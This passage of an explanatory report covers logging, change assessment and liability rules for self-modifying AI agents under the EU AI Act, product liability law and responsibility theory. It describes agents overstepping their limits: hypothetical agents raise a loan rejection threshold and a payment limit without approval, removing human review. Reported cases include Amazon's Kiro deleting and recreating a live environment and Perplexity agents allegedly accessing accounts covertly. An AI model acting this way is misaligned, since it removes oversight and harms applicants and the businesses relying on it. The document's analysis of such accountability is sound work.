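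The six-month retention period for logs is a minimum, and it is too short for many investigations. If a lender deletes every log after exactly six months, an applicant rejected in January who complains in August will find no record of the decision. Auditors reviewing a year's decisions would have logs for only half of them.

Each party's duty covers only the logs it controls. If a vendor hosts the whole system, the lender may have few logs to keep, and the duty falls mainly on the vendor. If the system also calls a credit-data service run by another company, that service's logs may be outside the control of both the lender and the vendor. The lender can cover those logs by contract, for example by requiring the service to keep them for two years and hand them over on request.

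An authority can request the logs a provider controls if it gives its reasons. This makes the authority the forum that Bovens considers essential to accountability, provided the logs still exist when it requests them.

### Explaining a decision to the person it affects

Article 86 gives a person the right to an explanation when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a high-risk Annex III system, except for critical infrastructure systems. The right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must clearly explain the system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision.

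A hypothetical lender scores applicants for consumer loans from 0 to 1,000. Software rejects anyone below 500, and a person reviews scores from 500 to 599. An optimising agent, told to clear the review queue, raises the automatic rejection threshold to 580. The next day the software rejects an applicant who scored 560.

To explain that rejection, the lender needs the score, the data behind it, the limit in force at the time and the fact that nobody reviewed the case. A transcript of the model's reasoning would be less useful to the applicant. It's unclear whether the lender also has to disclose that the limit had been 500 the day before. The change isn't obviously a "main element" of the decision, although it is why the applicant lost the chance of a human review.

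### When a change creates a new system

Before selling or using a high-risk system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, a procedure for showing that the system meets the Act's requirements. A later change can make that assessment out of date. Article 3(23), as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines a substantial modification as a change that was not foreseen or planned in the initial assessment and that either affects compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems or alters the system's intended purpose.

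After a substantial modification, the system needs a new conformity assessment, even if the same deployer continues to use it. *Article 43*, as published on the European Commission's website, makes an exception for systems that continue to learn after release. A change is not a substantial modification if the provider determined it at the initial assessment and described it in the technical documentation.

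The European Commission's *Recital 128* page explains "learning" as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out", which seems broad enough to include an agent editing a limit, though the word alone doesn't make that obvious. The question may not matter much, because the general definition also excludes changes planned in the initial assessment.

Recitals explain a law's purpose and can't override its articles. This recital is stricter than Article 3(23) because it would require a new assessment for a change that "may affect" compliance, while the article refers to a change that does affect it. A cautious provider would test any change that might affect compliance and keep the results to show whether it did.

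Suppose the lender's vendor had tested rejection limits from 480 to 520 and documented that range. The rules would probably apply as follows:

| Change | Likely result |
|---|---|
| The agent moves the limit from 500 to 510 | Planned in advance, so no new assessment |
| The agent moves the limit from 500 to 580 | Outside the plan, and some applicants lose human review, so probably a substantial modification |
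| The vendor replaces a database without affecting compliance | Unplanned, but not a substantial modification |
| A system that advised loan officers starts deciding alone | A change in the intended purpose, so a substantial modification unless planned |

The move to 580 depends on a judgement about whether it complies with the Act, which requires effective human oversight. The new limit removes that oversight for applicants who score from 500 to 579. The lender could argue that people still oversee the system as a whole, but this would be more convincing if somebody had checked a sample of the automatic rejections.

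A series of small edits could also move the limit past 520. Article 3(23) refers to the initial conformity assessment, so it makes sense to compare the current version with the one the provider assessed.

It's also unclear how specific a plan has to be. A sentence such as "the system may optimise its thresholds" would cover almost any edit, but the provider could hardly have assessed all of them. A specified range of thresholds with test results is much safer. If an agent rewrites prompts, nobody can list the new ones in advance. The provider could instead assess a fixed procedure that every new prompt must pass, but it's unclear whether that would count as determining the changes in advance under the Act.

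### Who becomes the provider

Under Article 25, a deployer or other third party takes on the provider's duties if it does any of the following:

- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system already on the market;
- makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system that stays high-risk;
- changes the intended purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk.

The original provider then stops being the provider of that particular system, though it usually still has to cooperate and supply information.

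If the lender's own agent raises the limit to 580, the lender may therefore take on all of a provider's duties, including technical documentation and the new conformity assessment. Providers of credit systems carry out this assessment themselves, without an outside body, so the lender would be checking a change that none of its staff chose to make to a system that another company designed.

The definition of a substantial modification doesn't require a person to make the change, so an agent's edit can qualify. But Article 25 concerns a party that "makes" the modification and doesn't specify who that is when software acts. The most natural reading is that it's the lender, because the lender ran the agent under its own authority. If the vendor supplied the agent with editing rights on by default, the lender could argue that the vendor made the change. To settle the dispute, both would need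 a record of who enabled those rights and of the vendor's instructions about them.

When the agent begins monitoring clerks, the company could argue that the system's intended purpose has not changed. The Act defines intended purpose by what the provider writes in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation, and an agent can change what a system does without changing any of these. The argument becomes much weaker once a manager knows about the monitoring and lets it continue.

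### The FDA's plans for future changes

US medical-device law has a more developed version of the same idea. Since December 2022, a statute has let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorise a predetermined change control plan together with the device. The manufacturer can then make the planned changes without a new submission for each one. A change outside the plan may need a new submission.

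The FDA's guidance for AI-enabled devices, final since December 2024, is advisory, unlike the statute, which is binding. It recommends that a plan describe the specific changes, explain how the manufacturer will develop, test and release them, and assess their benefits and risks. For example, a plan for software that reads heart scans might allow retraining on images from two new scanner models. It would specify the test data, the lowest acceptable accuracy, and what happens if the new version falls below that accuracy.

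The FDA reviews the plan before the device goes on sale, whereas under the EU Act the provider of a credit system assesses its own plan. The FDA also expects the plan to include a testing procedure, which resolves some of the uncertainty about prompts. An agent could write new prompt text each time, as long as the change is of a type the plan describes and the text passes the same tests.

The FDA's plans cover only medical devices, but the company in the invoice case could copy the format. Its plan might let the optimising agent raise the payment limit to at most €6,000, and only after the approving agent had caught all of 59 past duplicates. That result would give 95% confidence that the approving agent misses fewer than 5% of similar duplicates. The increase to €20,000 would then have been outside the plan, and the payment service could have rejected it.

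### Two draft standards for logging

The Act leaves much of the technical detail to standards. Following a standard is voluntary, but once the EU cites one in its Official Journal, a provider that follows it is presumed to conform with the legal requirements the standard covers. Two draft standards deal with logs. According to *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026), the international draft, ISO/IEC 24970, supplies the technical specification, and the European draft, prEN 18229-1, connects it to the Act.

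ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), an earlier draft of the international standard, groups the triggers for logging as follows:

| Source of the trigger | Examples in the draft | A possible entry in the invoice case |
|---|---|---|
| Operation | Software errors, unusual inputs, possible attacks, user requests and their outcomes | "Cut the backlog", and the change of limit that followed |
| Automated monitoring | Unwanted bias, changes in model behaviour, inputs outside the intended range | A €14,000 invoice reaching an agent tested only below €5,000 |
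| Human oversight | Interventions by users or operators | None, because nobody intervened |

The named triggers don't specifically include changes the system makes to its own rules. The new limit might be recorded as the outcome of the manager's request, but an agent that edits its workflow on a schedule would have no such request.

The draft requires logs to link related events where this is necessary to manage risk, relevant to the system's purpose and technically feasible. That could include linking the new limit to the double payment four days later. The provider must also document how it chose which events to log, how accurate its timestamps are, and what the system does when the log runs out of space. Organisations must identify their requirements for protecting the log's integrity, but the draft presents a check for tampering as something logging *can* include.

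VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by a German engineering association that sells advice on the subject, describes what the logs must contain. Much of this concerns errors, including their severity, the operation that failed, any retries and the recovery steps. These fields would help less in the invoice case, where no software reported an error.

*AI trustworthiness framework*, a draft from the European Committee for Standardization (CEN), comes closer to addressing changes that agents make to their own workflows. It has a separate clause on events that indicate potential substantial modifications. It defines traceability under Article 12 as being able to reconstruct enough from the logs to verify that the system matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. A log without version numbers would probably fail that test. The draft also counts an expected change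 that doesn't happen as an event, so a missing approval, which is otherwise easy to overlook, could count as one.

Under CEN's draft, where harm would be irreversible, the provider has to keep the logs until somebody could identify the harm and attribute it, which may take much longer than six months. But in the draft, "harm" means injury to health or interference with fundamental rights, so a purely financial loss like the second €14,000 payment wouldn't count.

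Neither standard was final in June 2026, so both texts could still change. The European draft had entered its public enquiry on 28 May, and the international one had reached the final-draft stage. The standards catalogue lists planned publication dates of 30 May 2027 for the European standard and 14 June 2027 for the European adoption of ISO/IEC 24970, though ISO may publish its own version earlier. If CEN meets its date, providers of Annex III systems will have about six months to apply the European standard before the rules take effect.

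In July 2026, the British standards body BSI published a related standard, EN 18286, on the documented quality-management system that the Act requires of providers (Lagonsin, 2026, *BSI sets AI quality standard for EU high-risk systems*). CEN's logging draft takes its basic definition of traceability from EN 18286.

### The Spanish supervisor's advice

Until the logging standards are ready, a records guide by Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA (2025), is one of the more practical documents. It isn't binding, and AESIA planned to update it after the 2026 amendment. The guide starts from the risks the provider has already identified. For each measure against a risk, the provider decides whether it needs a record to show that the measure worked, then chooses the record's fields and names someone responsible.

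AESIA's list of common fields goes well beyond Article 12. It includes the model's version and configuration, the source of the input data, the outputs, any alerts, and links to related records. In the lender's case, the configuration would include the limit of 580.

The guide's worked examples are less consistent. Its sample record for a biometric attendance system includes system changes, such as software updates. The sample for a system that helps decide promotions includes the time, user, candidate's profile, scores and reasons for the decision, but no system changes or model version. A company that copied the promotion example could explain each decision but might not notice that the criteria had changed between two candidates.

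AESIA's advice on storage also covers the people who read and delete records:

- Log each access to the records, with the user, permission level, location and time.
- Keep a separate copy for everyday reading, so that nobody has to open the main one.
- Authorise and document every deletion, and suspend deletion of records involved in legal proceedings.
- Consider giving the capture of records to someone outside the system's development and administration.

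Suspending deletion matters because a routine six-month schedule could otherwise destroy the evidence in a dispute. The suggestion about independent capture comes from AESIA's promotion example. Independent capture would suit self-editing workflows well, since the people who maintain an optimising agent may not want to record its mistakes.

### Other duties that affect agent records

The GDPR already applies, whether or not a system is high-risk. Article 22 restricts decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on people. Where the law allows such a decision based on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention and contest the result. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the EU's Court of Justice held that a person can also demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that providing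 a complex formula isn't enough. A lender that lets an agent decide loan applications therefore needs a record of the rules used for each decision, as well as evidence that any human reviewer could change the outcome.

Financial law often requires businesses to keep records longer than the AI Act does. German businesses, for example, generally have to keep invoices for eight years. This requirement covers the two copies of the invoice but not necessarily the approving agent's context or the version of the payment rules. Under the AI Act, financial institutions subject to EU rules on internal governance keep the logs of their high-risk systems as part of their financial-services documentation.

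Rule 17a-4 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission explicitly addresses tampering. Brokers must keep electronic records either in a form that nobody can rewrite or erase, or with a complete, time-stamped trail of every change and deletion. The trail must identify the individual responsible, where applicable. If an agent edits a record, the broker will need the delegation chain to find that individual.

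Illinois SB 315 provides for independent audits from 2028, whereas METR examined OpenAI's agents by invitation. Even a mandatory audit can't recover records that nobody kept, so a company that expects an audit in 2028 should decide before then what to log.

Singapore's voluntary *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that organisations limit what agents can do and decide which actions need human approval. The companion report to the Singapore Consensus, by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), includes traceable identity among its ten principles for managing agents. It divides responsibility among developers, deployers, cloud platforms and open-source projects, and describes practices for systems of many agents as still a subject of research. The Consensus is scientific advice and is not legally binding.

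### Duties, records and gaps

| Duty or advice | Legal force | Record that would satisfy it | Gap that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic logging (AI Act, Article 12) | Binding on high-risk systems from December 2027 or August 2028 | Time-stamped events, including each change of limit and the version in force | The provider chooses most of the events, and no express rule covers tampering |
| Log retention (Articles 19 and 26(6)) | Binding from the same dates | The logs, for at least six months | Complaints may come later, and another company may control some logs |
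| Explanation of a decision (Article 86) | Binding, for most Annex III uses | The data, score, limit and any human review | The reason for an earlier change of limit may stay undisclosed |
| Assessment of changes (Articles 3(23), 25 and 43(4)) | Binding on high-risk systems | The documented plan, each change compared with it, test results, and who gave the agent editing rights | It is unclear how specific a plan must be and who "makes" an agent's change |
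| Safeguards for automated decisions (GDPR) | Binding now | The personal data and rules applied, and the reviewer's power to change the result | Decisions about companies are generally outside it |
| Financial record-keeping | Binding now, varying by country and sector | Invoices, accounts and, for US brokers, protected records or a full trail of changes | The agent's context and prompts may be missing |
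| Independent audits (Illinois SB 315) | State law, with audits from 2028 | Records that an outsider can check against other sources | An audit can't restore missing records |
| Change control plans (FDA) | Statute, with advisory guidance | The authorised plan, and test results for each new version | Only medical devices are eligible |
| prEN 18229-1 and ISO/IEC 24970 | Voluntary, and still drafts in June 2026 | Linked events, and the reasons for choosing them | The texts may change, and financial loss alone isn't "harm" in the European draft |
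| Spanish and Singaporean guidance | Advice | Model version, configuration, agent identity, approvals and a log of access | A company can ignore it without penalty |

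## Who is responsible when a system changes its own process

Suppose the company in the invoice case has a complete record of every prompt, document, permission and payment. The company could use it to identify several people and companies that contributed to the double payment, but it would find nobody who chose the €20,000 limit.

| Party | Contribution | Likely defence |
|---|---|---|
| The manager | Told the agent to "cut the backlog" | "I never mentioned payment limits" |
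| The company | Let the agent edit payment settings without review | "We used the product as the vendor supplied it" |
| The agent's vendor | Built in the power to edit settings | "The customer could have switched it off" |
| The model's developer | Trained the model | "We didn't know that anyone would use it to set payment limits" |

Each defence is at least partly true. Philosophers disagree about whether a case like this leaves anyone responsible for the change.

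### Unpredictable machines and many hands

Andreas Matthias named the problem in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). On the traditional view, people are responsible for a machine only if they know enough about its behaviour and have enough control over it. The operator of an ordinary machine is responsible for misusing it, and the manufacturer is responsible if it doesn't work as specified. But a machine that keeps learning follows rules that neither of them wrote. Matthias concluded that neither can fairly be held responsible for behaviour they couldn't have predicted, even in principle. Society would have to either give up these machines, which he thought unrealistic, or face a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility can't close.

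The optimising agent partly fits this description, since nobody could have predicted that it would find an expired memo and settle on €20,000. But the company didn't need to predict those details to foresee that an agent told to shorten a queue, and free to change the limit that creates the queue, might well change the limit. Negligence law is similar in that a defendant need only have foreseen the general kind of harm, not exactly how it came about, as The Business Times' *Who is accountable when an AI agent decides?* explains. Matthias's argument would be stronger if the company had capped the limit, tested every change, and still lost money in a way that no competent person would have guarded against.

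Helen Nissenbaum's *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996) describes the problem of many hands, which can arise even without learning machines. When many people build and run a system, there may be no single person who both caused a harm and was at fault. Nissenbaum listed three other barriers to accountability: treating software bugs as inevitable, blaming the computer, and owning software without accepting liability for it. She thought society could lower all four barriers.

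The invoice case fits Nissenbaum's account better than Matthias's, because each of the four parties did something ordinary and the loss came from the combination. A good record helps here because it shows what each party did. The company can't blame "the system" when the log shows who gave the agent its editing rights.

The record could also help people blame the wrong person. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish examined accidents such as the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France flight 447. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argued that the human nearest to an automated system can likewise absorb the blame when it fails, even if they had little control, and that this protects the technology's reputation.

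In the invoice case, that person is the manager, whose exact words are at the start of the trace. The trace doesn't include the vendor's design meeting, where somebody decided that the agent could edit settings by default. The manager may still deserve some blame, depending on whether anyone had told them that the agent could change payment limits. The company should therefore record what it tells managers about an agent's powers.

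### Four gaps or none

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci argued in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that the debate had treated several distinct problems as one. A system can have one of the four responsibility gaps they identified without the others.

| Gap | What is missing | Does the invoice case have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Anyone who deserves blame, because nobody had the necessary knowledge or control | Probably not, since the company knowingly let the agent edit limits |
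| Moral accountability | People who can explain the system's behaviour to those it affects | Partly, because the agent's stated reason may not be its real one |
| Public accountability | Officials who can explain a decision to citizens | No, but a city council that paid its bills this way might have it |
| Active responsibility | People who know that preventing the harm is their job, and do it | Yes, because protecting the limit was nobody's job |

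Their remedy is to design the whole arrangement of people and machines for meaningful human control. The system should respond to the relevant human reasons, and at least one person should understand both what it can do and their own responsibility for it. The optimising agent failed the first condition because it responded to the manager's reason for wanting a shorter queue, but not to the company's reason for having a limit, which was to catch expensive mistakes. The second condition was not met either, because nobody at the company understood both the system's abilities and their own responsibility for it.

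In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), Daniel Tigard argues that the gap does not exist. He treats responsibility as a set of flexible practices rather than a single verdict, and thinks these practices can extend to new technology. People can trace bad conduct to a fault in whoever or whatever acted, ask for reasons, and impose consequences. In the invoice case, the company could attribute the bad edit to the optimising agent and correct it, ask the manager and the vendor for their reasons, and make one of them bear the cost.

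Tigard's conclusion is right for this case, but mainly because the company fell short in an ordinary way. His answer is less satisfying when everybody took reasonable care. Under those practices, somebody could still repair the agent and pay for the damage, but there might be nobody to blame. Matthias's gap, if it exists, is therefore widest where everyone was careful. To tell whether a case falls into it, an investigator has to establish how careful each party should have been.

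### The care that each party owed

A record can help assign responsibility by showing who gave the agent permission to edit the limit and what information each person received, though not whether they understood it. With reruns and tests, it can also support an estimate of what caused the loss. But it cannot show whether letting an agent edit limits without review was careless, because that depends on a standard outside the record.

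One well-known way to set that standard comes from a US case about a drifting barge, *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). Judge Learned Hand proposed that a party is negligent if it skips a precaution whose burden B is less than the probability of harm P times the size of the loss L:

B < P × L.

Suppose a review of the new limit would have cost €100 of the finance director's time, and the likely loss from a bad limit was €14,000. Skipping the review was negligent if the chance of that loss was above about 0.7%, because the expected loss was then more than €100. At a 5% chance, the expected loss was €700, so skipping the review was negligent, but at 0.5% it was only €70, so skipping it was reasonable. Nobody at the company estimated this chance, so even a perfect record wouldn't include it. The company could have made a rough estimate by testing the approving agent on old invoices. Courts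 rarely apply the formula with actual numbers, but they weigh the same factors.

Courts also consider what similar businesses do, which is of little help when the practice is new. Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) reports that a March 2026 internal briefing note about outages in Amazon's online shop listed among the contributing factors a new use of generative AI "for which best practices and safeguards are not yet fully established". It's hard to accuse an engineer of falling below a standard that the company says isn't fully established. The company might still be at fault for letting its engineers go ahead without one.

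### The Kiro outage

An earlier outage at Amazon shows how the same facts can support opposite conclusions. In December 2025, a service that Amazon Web Services (AWS) customers use to track their cloud spending failed in part of mainland China. The Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that the interruption lasted 13 hours. In its account, engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes, and Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment". Employees told the newspaper that Amazon gave its AI tools the same permissions as the person operating them. The engineers involved hadn't needed a second person's approval, which Amazon normally requires.

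Amazon replied in a public post that user error, not AI, caused the outage. It said an engineer's role had the wrong access settings, which could have happened with any developer tool or manual work. It also said the outage affected one service in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer had asked about it. Amazon told the Financial Times that Kiro requests authorisation before it acts unless someone changes that setting, and that this engineer had "broader permissions than expected".

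The two accounts are more compatible than they sound. In both, an engineer had too much access and the tool used it. Amazon's post doesn't address what Kiro chose to do. If the Financial Times is right about that, either narrower access or a less drastic repair would have prevented the outage, so the engineer's access and Kiro's choice each score 1 on Chockler and Halpern's measure of responsibility.

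Calling the incident "user error" means judging the engineer by the rule that nobody should work with more access than the task needs, while calling it "agent error" means judging Kiro by the rule that nobody should delete a working system to fix a fault in it. A full log could show whether Kiro asked for authorisation and who set up the engineer's role, but people would still have to decide which rule matters more.

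Amazon is right that a person with the same access could have done the same damage, but a person may have been less likely to do it. If agents choose drastic repairs more often than engineers do, Kiro's involvement was more than the "coincidence" Amazon called it. The company said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but its post gives no error rates. One senior AWS employee described this outage and another as "small but entirely foreseeable". If so, the people who decided how much access agents should have are more to blame than the engineer or Kiro.

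Neither account comes from a neutral party. Amazon sells Kiro to other companies, and GeekWire points out that this makes stories about AI-caused outages especially unwelcome. The employees were anonymous, and some of their colleagues doubted that the tools were useful. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false", but a spokesperson later told GeekWire that this event had happened elsewhere in Amazon, so the denial was about which part of the company had the outage.

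Other sources then treated the dispute as settled. OECD's *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, describes Kiro's changes as "unauthorized" and the event as a malfunction. Yet by both accounts, the engineer's access permitted the changes. A count of AI malfunctions based on such a database would rely on labels that the parties still dispute.

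The outages in Amazon's shop the following March raised the same question and were closer to the invoice case. In Amazon's account, an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki, much as the optimising agent relied on an expired memo. Amazon says the cause was that its systems let one user's mistake spread too far, which it considers unrelated to AI. Fortune (2026) reports that an internal document first listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, and that someone deleted the reference before engineers were due to discuss the incidents. A tamper-evident log would have preserved both versions of the document, but readers would still have to decide whether the reference was deleted because it was wrong or because it was embarrassing.

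### Product liability in the EU

Legislators can avoid some of these arguments by making a company liable whether or not it was careless. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the revised Product Liability Directive, does this for defective products, including software. It applies to products that enter the market or first come into use after 8 December 2026. A correction in May 2026 moved the date by one day, so some summaries, such as the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, still give 9 December.

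To illustrate the directive, suppose a manufacturer sells a home boiler with an AI agent that adjusts its settings. The agent raises the maximum water temperature from 50°C to 70°C to reduce complaints about cold showers, and the water scalds a resident.

The resident must prove that the boiler was defective and that the defect caused the injury, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and courts must consider any ability to keep learning after release when they judge this. The European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), which legislators finalised that September, states in its recitals that a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour "should remain liable" for the harm it causes. The recitals also treat AI systems as products, even when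 customers use them over the internet, and AI providers as manufacturers. EU law thus rejects Matthias's conclusion for these products, because a company can't escape liability by pointing to unpredictability that it designed in.

Manufacturers can normally escape liability by showing that a defect probably arose after the product went on sale. They lose this defence if the defect comes from software, a missing safety update or a substantial modification within their control. Control includes authorising or consenting to a modification, and being able to supply updates. A boiler manufacturer that can still send updates will therefore find it hard to use this defence when its own agent's edit caused the defect after the sale.

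If a landlord's separate agent rewrote a boiler's settings outside the manufacturer's control, the landlord could become liable as a manufacturer, much as a deployer can become a provider under the AI Act. The change would have to be substantial, and the landlord would then have to put the boiler into service commercially. The directive doesn't specify whether a manufacturer that lets outside agents edit the boiler's settings has consented to every edit they make. Under the recitals, merely making it technically possible to connect another product isn't consent, and a manufacturer would probably argue that allowing edits isn't either.

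Under one defence, which comes close to Matthias's position, a manufacturer isn't liable if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available at the time. But the relevant time includes the whole period when the product is within the manufacturer's control, and countries may exclude the defence in some circumstances. A manufacturer that receives logs of temperature changes every night would struggle to argue that nobody could have discovered the danger.

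### Withheld evidence and missing evidence

The boiler's change record is on the manufacturer's servers, where the resident can't see it. Under the directive, a resident who presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order disclosure. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and can protect trade secrets. It can also require the manufacturer to present the evidence in an understandable form, so ten million lines of raw log might not be enough.

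If the manufacturer doesn't disclose the relevant evidence, the court must presume that the boiler was defective. The court must also presume this if the boiler didn't meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm. According to the recitals, lacking a logging function that the law requires counts as such a failure. Once the resident has established the defect, the court presumes that it caused the injury if the injury is typical of such defects, as a scald is for a boiler that overheats water.

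Even after full disclosure, the resident's case may be excessively difficult to prove, for example because it depends on the inner workings of an AI model. If the resident then shows that the defect, the causal link or both are likely, the court must presume them. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions, and a detailed change record would be its best way to do so.

These rules work better when a company hides evidence than when it never collected any. The duty to disclose covers only what is "at the defendant's disposal", so a manufacturer that never logged temperature changes has nothing to disclose. Unless some law required a log, the resident has to rely on the argument about excessive difficulty. The resident has three years to sue after discovering the injury, the defect and the responsible company, and the overall limit is normally ten years after the product went on the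 market. The AI Act's minimum period for keeping logs is only six months, so logs may be deleted before the resident sues. A substantial modification starts a new ten-year period, so the date of an agent's edit can also determine whether a claim is still possible.

### Why the directive doesn't cover the double payment

None of this helps the company recover its €14,000, because the EU directive compensates only natural persons. It also excludes damage to data used professionally and to property used only for professional purposes. Even a self-employed plumber who paid a bill twice would probably get nothing, because the directive's recitals exclude pure economic loss, meaning lost money that doesn't result from injury or damage.

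The company can still sue under its contract with the vendor or under national negligence law, which the directive leaves in place. But it can't use the directive's presumptions or right to disclosure, though national law may have its own rules on these. A business should therefore negotiate access to the vendor's logs before it buys an agent.

### The defence that the AI acted alone

Outside product liability, a company may try to blame the AI. Air Canada made an early attempt, which failed in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It told him he could apply within 90 days of buying a ticket, even after travelling. Another page on the airline's website contradicted this, and the airline refused the refund.

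Air Canada argued that it couldn't be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal said this amounted to claiming that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and called it "a remarkable submission". News reports often attribute the phrase "separate legal entity" to the airline, but it was the tribunal's. The tribunal held that the chatbot was part of the website and that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make it accurate. Moffatt won C$812.02, including interest and fees.

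Evidence affected the outcome of this well-known case more than people may realize. Moffatt had a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. The airline provided no information about how the chatbot worked, relied on contract terms without producing them, and gave no evidence of what the reduced fare would have been. The tribunal inferred that any such evidence would not have supported the airline, and accepted Moffatt's figure for the fare. This inference resembles the presumption in the EU directive, but it came from an ordinary rule of evidence.

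*Moffatt* is a limited precedent for agents. Small-claims decisions don't bind other courts, and the chatbot only gave advice. The tribunal didn't explain what care would have been enough, so the case leaves the standard of care as unclear for chatbots as it is for payment limits.

Under California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". AB 316 added the section, which took effect on 1 January 2026. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) found no example of a defendant who had won with this argument. The law firm Baker Botts calls the law "narrow but targeted".

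Business groups feared that the bill would prevent defendants from presenting any evidence about how an AI system behaved. According to the California Legislature's analysis, amendments in September 2025 clarified that defendants can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. If the company sued the optimising agent's vendor in California, the vendor couldn't argue that the agent raised the limit by itself. But it could argue that nobody could have foreseen an agent relying on an expired memo, or that the company should have required a review. The vendor could therefore still cite the agent's autonomy as a reason the harm was hard to foresee, and the courts will have to decide how much of that argument the statute allows.

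### Authority, intent and the rulings of 2026

Courts could also apply the law of agency, which governs people who act for others. According to Mondaq's *Agentic AI Part II*, courts are unlikely to treat an AI system as a legal person and will probably ask whether the company that deployed it authorised its conduct. Authority can be express, as in a written instruction or a permission setting, or implied by the nature of the task or a habit of not objecting to similar actions. The manager never expressly authorised a higher limit, but if the agent had raised limits before and nobody had objected, a court might find implied authority. A company can also ratify an unauthorised act by knowingly accepting its benefits. If the manager noticed the new limit on the second day and kept it because the queue was shorter, the company would have little chance of denying responsibility for the edit.

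In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court in California let job applicants pursue discrimination claims against a company that sells screening software, on the theory that the company had acted as the employers' agent. The "agent" in that case is the vendor, not its software. The ruling helps claimants by showing that a vendor that takes over part of a customer's decisions can become a defendant.

In the clearest 2026 ruling on AI agents, a US appeals court held on 5 August that Amazon was unlikely to succeed in its claim against the AI company Perplexity, whose agents had allegedly broken the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act by covertly accessing customers' Amazon accounts. The Indian Express' *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* notes that those agents were acting for human users. The ruling is therefore a poor guide to cases where an agent takes an action nobody requested. The Act requires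 intent, and according to law firms that the newspaper cites, no court has decided how to establish intent when a program rather than a person breaks in.

In a Stanford white paper described in Mondaq's *When Your AI Agent Acts On Its Own*, Daniel Gervais and John Nay propose that courts could treat an agent's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose without making it a legal person. Courts already attribute intent to corporations, which have no minds. Responsibility would fall on the people or companies behind the agent. Gervais and Nay would consider five factors, including how far the agent went beyond its instructions and whether anyone can reconstruct its behaviour. The optimising agent went well beyond its instruction to "cut the backlog", which their approach would treat as legally important, but a court would still have to choose between the manager, the company and the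 vendor.

Congress may settle part of this question first. In October 2026, Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which could make both agent builders and the businesses that run agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking, though not for a badly chosen payment limit. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) describes the bill as not yet passed.

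### Ways to assign responsibility in advance

Because so much is unsettled after a loss, companies and legislators can try to assign responsibility beforehand. The simplest way is to name an owner for each workflow. If the finance director had owned the payment process, protecting the limit would have been somebody's job, which would have closed the gap in active responsibility. Elish's objection is that an owner who can't stop the agent and has no time to read its changes is there only to take the blame. The owner therefore needs the power to switch off the agent's editing rights, and the company should be able to show that the owner has used it.

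A company can also require approval for every change. After the Kiro outage, Amazon made peer review mandatory for access to its live systems, but The Stack points out that Amazon didn't say who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers access by agents. Approval puts a human decision on record and would probably have stopped the €20,000 limit. But if people approve changes without really checking them, approval only makes the person who signed easier to blame and the company look more careful than it was.

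Strict liability makes a party pay regardless of fault, so nobody has to decide how much care that party owed. Nissenbaum called for it for consumer software in 1996. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, questions whether negligence is an adequate basis for claims if reasonable care can't eliminate the risk that agents will harm outsiders. A victim could then suffer a loss even though nobody was negligent. Strict liability would address the practical part of Matthias's problem by compensating the victim, but it wouldn't make anyone blameworthy.

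If the vendor always pays for losses, it will cover customers who gave their agents unlimited access, and careful customers will share the cost through higher prices. The company in the invoice case could have capped the limit in a minute, while the vendor didn't know what a sensible limit was. A court could reduce the award when the customer was at fault, as the EU directive allows for injured persons, but it would still have to decide how much care the customer owed.

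A contract can divide the risk more precisely. The vendor might pay for errors within an agreed range of settings, and the customer for everything outside it. The stronger party tends to write the terms. Dickinson Wright reports that one large AI provider's updated commercial terms make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. Nissenbaum described this pattern, ownership without liability, thirty years ago. A contract also binds only those who sign it. The European Union's directive prevents manufacturers from using a contract to limit what they owe an injured person, but lets a company that has paid the victim seek the money from others that are liable. The directive does not cover the double payment, so the contract may determine who bears the whole €14,000.

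Insurance reimburses a company without requiring it to prove who was at fault, and an insurer can demand limits on an agent's access before selling a policy. But insurers set prices from past losses, and an agent's risk changes when it rewrites its workflow. Losses may also arrive together, because thousands of customers can depend on one model, and a single bad update could make all their agents fail in the same week. Full cover also gives a company less reason to read its change records.

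### When good logs help the other side

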